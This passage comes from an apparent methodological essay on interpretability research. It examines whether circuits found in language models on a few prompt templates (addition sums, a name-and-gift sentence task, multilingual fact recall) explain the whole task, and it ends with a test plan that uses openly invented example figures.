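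The choice of facts may make the languages look more alike than they are. Fierro and colleagues kept only facts that a model completed correctly, and for each fact they picked a template that worked. EuroLLM had 2,332 such facts in English but only 308 in Korean. It had so few in Japanese, Hebrew and Persian that they left those languages out of its analysis, and they did the same for XGLM. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that, within each language it examined, a model is more likely to recall facts that occur often in its training data. So the Korean facts that passed the filter are probably among the most common, which are also the most likely to involve exact recall. Fierro and colleagues compared the same facts across languages where they had enough of them, but that comparison can't show how a model handles a fact it knows in English but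 gets wrong in Korean.

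## What a circuit found on templates entitles researchers to claim

Papers that report an addition circuit usually present it as an account of how the model adds, although the researchers found it on only one or a few kinds of prompt. The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The circuit is faithful on these prompts.
2. The prompts represent the task.
3. The model handles the whole task in one way.
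4. Therefore, the circuit explains how the model does the task.

### What each premise needs

Template studies test whether a circuit is faithful on their prompts by running it on problems not used to find it. Passing this test shows only that the circuit is enough to reproduce the behaviour, and other circuits may be enough too. Rai and colleagues cite *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

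Whether the prompts represent the task is a question about sampling. Trott compares interpretability with sciences that study a sample to learn about a population, and notes that cognitive science has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialized countries. He writes about samples of models and mentions prompts only in a footnote, but prompts raise the same problem. A thousand random sums of the form "a + b =" are an excellent sample of that template, but they include no word problems. To show that their prompts represent the task, researchers would have to say which questions they want to draw conclusions about, such as the sums people ask models to do, and then sample from those.

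A better sample doesn't help much if the model handles different prompts in different ways. A single circuit can be faithful to prompts that rely on different mechanisms, as Rai and colleagues showed with their mixture of additions and box questions. This can happen even when the mixture is unequal. In GPT-2 small, when only 30% of the prompts came from the gift task and the rest asked the model to continue a repeated list, the circuit was 88% as faithful to the gift task as a circuit found on that task alone.

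So a more varied dataset can make the inference worse, because it is more likely to mix mechanisms without the researcher noticing. But if the model handled every sum in the same way, a single template would represent addition well enough. Most of the argument therefore depends on the premise that the model has one way of doing the task, and studies of a single template don't test that premise. Evidence for it has to come from comparing kinds of prompt, for example by running a circuit found on one kind on prompts of another, or by moving activations between them.

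### What can be said for templates

Controlled prompts let researchers isolate the cause of a difference between circuits. If two questions differ in wording, length, numbers and word order, any of these could be the cause. Rai and colleagues compared only variants that differed in one respect, so they could attribute a failed transfer to that change. When they compared sums of two and three numbers, they kept the answer the same where possible, as with 10 + 50 and 10 + 30 + 20. Even the evidence against relying on one template comes mostly from experiments that use several.

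A narrow claim can also be true and useful. Trott distinguishes idiographic research, which describes an individual case, from nomothetic research, which looks for generalizations. If the aim is to describe one model, he says, a list of the heads involved may be enough. The same reasoning applies to a single kind of prompt. Nikankin and colleagues' account of how Llama3-8B solves "226 − 68 =" could be correct whatever the model does with word problems, and if it is, it refutes the claim that language models always work through sums column by column. Later researchers can also use narrow findings to decide what to look for. When Feucht and colleagues studied questions about months, they found neurons with the same periods as the circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark had described for plain sums.

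This defence covers claims about the prompts in the experiment, but not a title like *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* when the main evidence comes from sums of numbers below 100, with one template for each of three models. It also doesn't help someone who wants to change how a model adds, because users will write sums in ways the researchers never tried. For such cases, Wu and colleagues sensibly suggest trusting an intervention more when the circuits for different templates are more alike.

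### The same heads with different inputs

Even when two kinds of prompt use the same parts, the model may not be doing the same thing with them. The best evidence for this comes from Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, who studied the gift task. Their method traces a circuit for a single prompt from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt. It starts from the way an attention head scores a pair of tokens:

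attention score = x · Ω · y

Here x is the residual stream at the token where the head writes its output, y is the residual stream at the token it reads from, and Ω is a matrix derived from the head's weights. The researchers split Ω into pairs of directions. A signal is what one earlier component adds along one of these directions. The researchers remove the signals with the largest estimated effects, one after another, until the head no longer attends much to the token it reads from. The removed signals caused the attention, and the researchers use the same method to trace the heads that produced them.

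Researchers used 3,000 prompts with 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced circuits on the prompts that each model completed correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording separated them cleanly.

One important head in GPT-2 small, head 9 in layer 9, moves the recipient's name to the end of the sentence whether the recipient is named first or second. But in typical circuits for the two orders, the combined signals it received at the last token pointed in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark Kelly as the second item in a pair, and head 9 uses that mark to select her name. When the recipient comes first, this cue doesn't help, and the head uses more general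 cues about sentence structure. Franco and colleagues also found the reverse, where different heads in the two circuits received very similar signals.

Rai and colleagues used a different method, and their scores also support the split in GPT-2 small. On recipient-first sentences, the recipient-first circuit scored 0.59 and the giver-first circuit scored 0.55. On giver-first sentences, the giver-first circuit scored 0.85 and the recipient-first circuit scored 0.52. The own-prompt advantage is therefore 0.59 + 0.85 − 0.52 − 0.55 = 0.37. It is 0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and −0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so there is little sign that these larger models specialize by name order.

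When circuits group by prompt wording, the difference between groups can be a small extra step rather than a new procedure. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about people "working at the store" with one about people "commuting to the station". Most of the processing matched, but the second prompt contains the word "to" twice, and the model used one attention head an additional time, apparently to mark which "to" comes before the recipient.

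Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and tested mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks appeared in all four languages. But when they compared signals, the circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated with how much the languages differ in syntax (0.83) and ancestry (0.88). Correlations were similar in Gemma-2 2B. However, four languages make only six pairs, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

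A model could use the same procedure with different signals. For example, it could use different directions to mark the same thing in two languages. The evidence from name order is stronger because the cues seem to differ. However, a language model wrote the descriptions of the signals, and in an automatic check, only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted them better than random text. The head's inputs differ whether or not these descriptions are accurate, but the explanation of that difference relies on them.

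We would also learn less from the method about addition than about the gift task, because it doesn't trace what causes an MLP block to send a signal. It could show whether the operands in a word problem and a symbolic sum reach the last token through the same signals, but not whether the late MLP blocks then add them in the same way.

### What can carry over

Trott lists five ways in which a finding about one model may hold for another. Most can be adapted to compare two kinds of prompt in a single model, as in the last column of the table.

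| Respect | Two models agree if | Two kinds of prompt agree if |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | both have parts that do the same job | some parts do the same job for both |
| Positional | those parts are in similar layers | the same heads, blocks or neurons do the job |
| Developmental | the parts emerge at a similar point in training | the parts begin to matter for both at a similar point in training |
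| Relational | the parts interact with other parts in the same way | the parts receive and send the same kinds of information |
| Configurational | the parts correspond to similar regions or shapes among the weights or activations | the activations have the same form, such as circles |

Head 9 in GPT-2 small has the same function and position in both name orders, but its relations to other heads differ. Feucht and colleagues' 28 addition neurons are a similar case, since their inputs take a different form in plain sums than in questions about months.

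Trott tested two of these respects on heads that attend to the previous token. For each of four small Pythia models, he used nine versions that differed only in their random seeds. The heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but their layer varied, even between versions of the same model. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or 4. He measured only where the heads attend, so the experiment doesn't show whether they contribute to the model's predictions in the same way.

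He thinks two circuits must at least have the same function to count as the same, and that this is probably the only strict requirement. By that standard, measuring the overlap between circuits found with two wordings is less important, because overlap shows whether their positions agree, not their functions. Claims about how "language models" add generalize from some prompts to others and from some models to others, and each generalization needs its own evidence.

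### Four responses and their costs

Researchers who accept that circuits depend on the prompts can respond in several ways.

| Response | Extra work | What researchers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the claim to the template | almost none | conclusions about other ways of asking |
| Group the prompts before looking for circuits | scores for every prompt, a choice of how many groups to use, and an interpretation of each group | a single account of the task |
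| Keep only what the templates share | a separate circuit for every template | the differences between templates |
| Define a task as the prompts that engage one circuit | a test of whether each new prompt engages it | the task they originally asked about |

Limiting the claim to what was tested takes the least work and should be the default. Researchers should state the scope wherever they make the claim, not just add "on our dataset" at the end of the paper. For example, they could claim to explain how a model solves "a + b =" for numbers below 100 when it gets the answer right.

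Grouping prompts is worth the effort when the aim is to discover which differences between them matter. But Rai and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a good way to assign a new prompt to a group. Without one, researchers can describe the prompts they have studied but can't predict which circuit the model will use on a new one. Researchers looking for a common core can keep only the shared parts, provided they also report what they discarded.

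Redefining the task, as Wu and colleagues propose, could be circular. If researchers define addition as the prompts that engage the circuit found on "44 + 22 =", then a word problem that relies on other parts of the model counts as a different task, and no result could contradict the claim that the model adds in one way.

The definition can still be useful if researchers can describe the resulting groups without mentioning the circuit. If one group contained all the sums without carries, that would be a discovery, because anyone can see whether a sum has a carry without looking inside the model. Researchers could then predict which circuit a new sum will engage and test the prediction.

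Another difficulty is that similarity between circuits is a matter of degree. In the box task, Rai and colleagues compared circuits for questions about eight positions in a list in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The overlap was 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring positions but 0.41 for the first and the eighth. A cutoff of 0.6 would therefore put each position in the same task as its neighbour, but the first and eighth in different tasks. Sun's grouping of addition circuits into families also depended on the cutoff. Wu and colleagues concede that there is no principled way yet to determine which templates engage the same circuit.

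### A test plan for one addition circuit

Suppose researchers want to claim that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses the circuit found on "a + b =" whenever it adds two whole numbers with a result below 1,000. They could test this as follows:

1. **Find the circuit.** Use 1,000 sums of numbers from 10 to 299, with and without carries, and fix the method and circuit size before looking at other formats. Use some corrupted prompts that change the numbers and others that change the operation, because a circuit may carry numbers in every format but recognize addition in only one. Analyse solved and unsolved sums separately.
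2. **Hold out formats.** Write the same sums as new questions, Python code, word problems, number words and questions in Spanish, always asking for the answer in digits. Add questions from real users. Replacing one number below 1,000 with another in a user's question gives a corrupted prompt of the same length. Find a separate circuit for each format as a standard of comparison.
3. **Hold out operands.** Test sums of numbers from 300 to 499. Use edges between components here, not single neurons, because different results can rely on different heuristic neurons.
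4. **Measure the noise floor.** To include the choice of discovery prompts as well as test prompts, split the original sums into random halves ten times, find a circuit on each half, and run all 20 circuits on every format.
5. **Add an unrelated task.** Find a circuit of the same size for copying a number, as in "Paul has 44 apples and 22 pears. How many pears does he have?" This task has similar wording and a numerical answer but requires no addition. If it scored 0.55 on a new format, as Rai and colleagues' list circuit did on addition, a score of 0.60 for the addition circuit would be weak evidence.
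6. **Intervene in both directions.** Switch off the parts of the addition circuit that the copying circuit lacks, and check whether the model can still add and copy. Then copy the circuit's late activations between formats, using different numbers in the two prompts.

The next table shows three possible outcomes for word problems. All the figures are invented, and the noise floor is 0.05. On their own prompts, the word-problem circuit scores 0.95 and the symbol circuit 0.94. The model normally solves 90% of the word problems and 90% of the copying problems.

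| Test | One circuit | Shared core with extra parts | Separate circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol circuit run on word problems | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Word-problem circuit run on symbols | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Copying circuit run on word problems | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Word problems solved with the symbol circuit's own parts off | 5% | 8% | 80% |
| Copying problems solved with the same parts off | 85% | 85% | 85% |
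| Answer to a story about 12 + 7 after copying from "9 + 8 =" | 17 | 17 | 19 |

The first outcome supports the general claim for word problems. In the second, the symbol circuit is necessary but not sufficient for word problems, and the model can use its result. The researchers could then claim that the formats share the calculation, and look for the extra parts that process the story. The third outcome would refute the general claim. If accuracy on copying problems had also collapsed when the researchers switched off the parts, the knockout results would show only that the model was damaged.

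How much researchers can claim also depends on how many formats they test. If ten independently chosen formats all passed, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 26% of formats of that kind would fail (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 passes and no failures. One clear failure disproves a claim about every way of writing a sum, and the researchers should then state which formats the circuit does cover.
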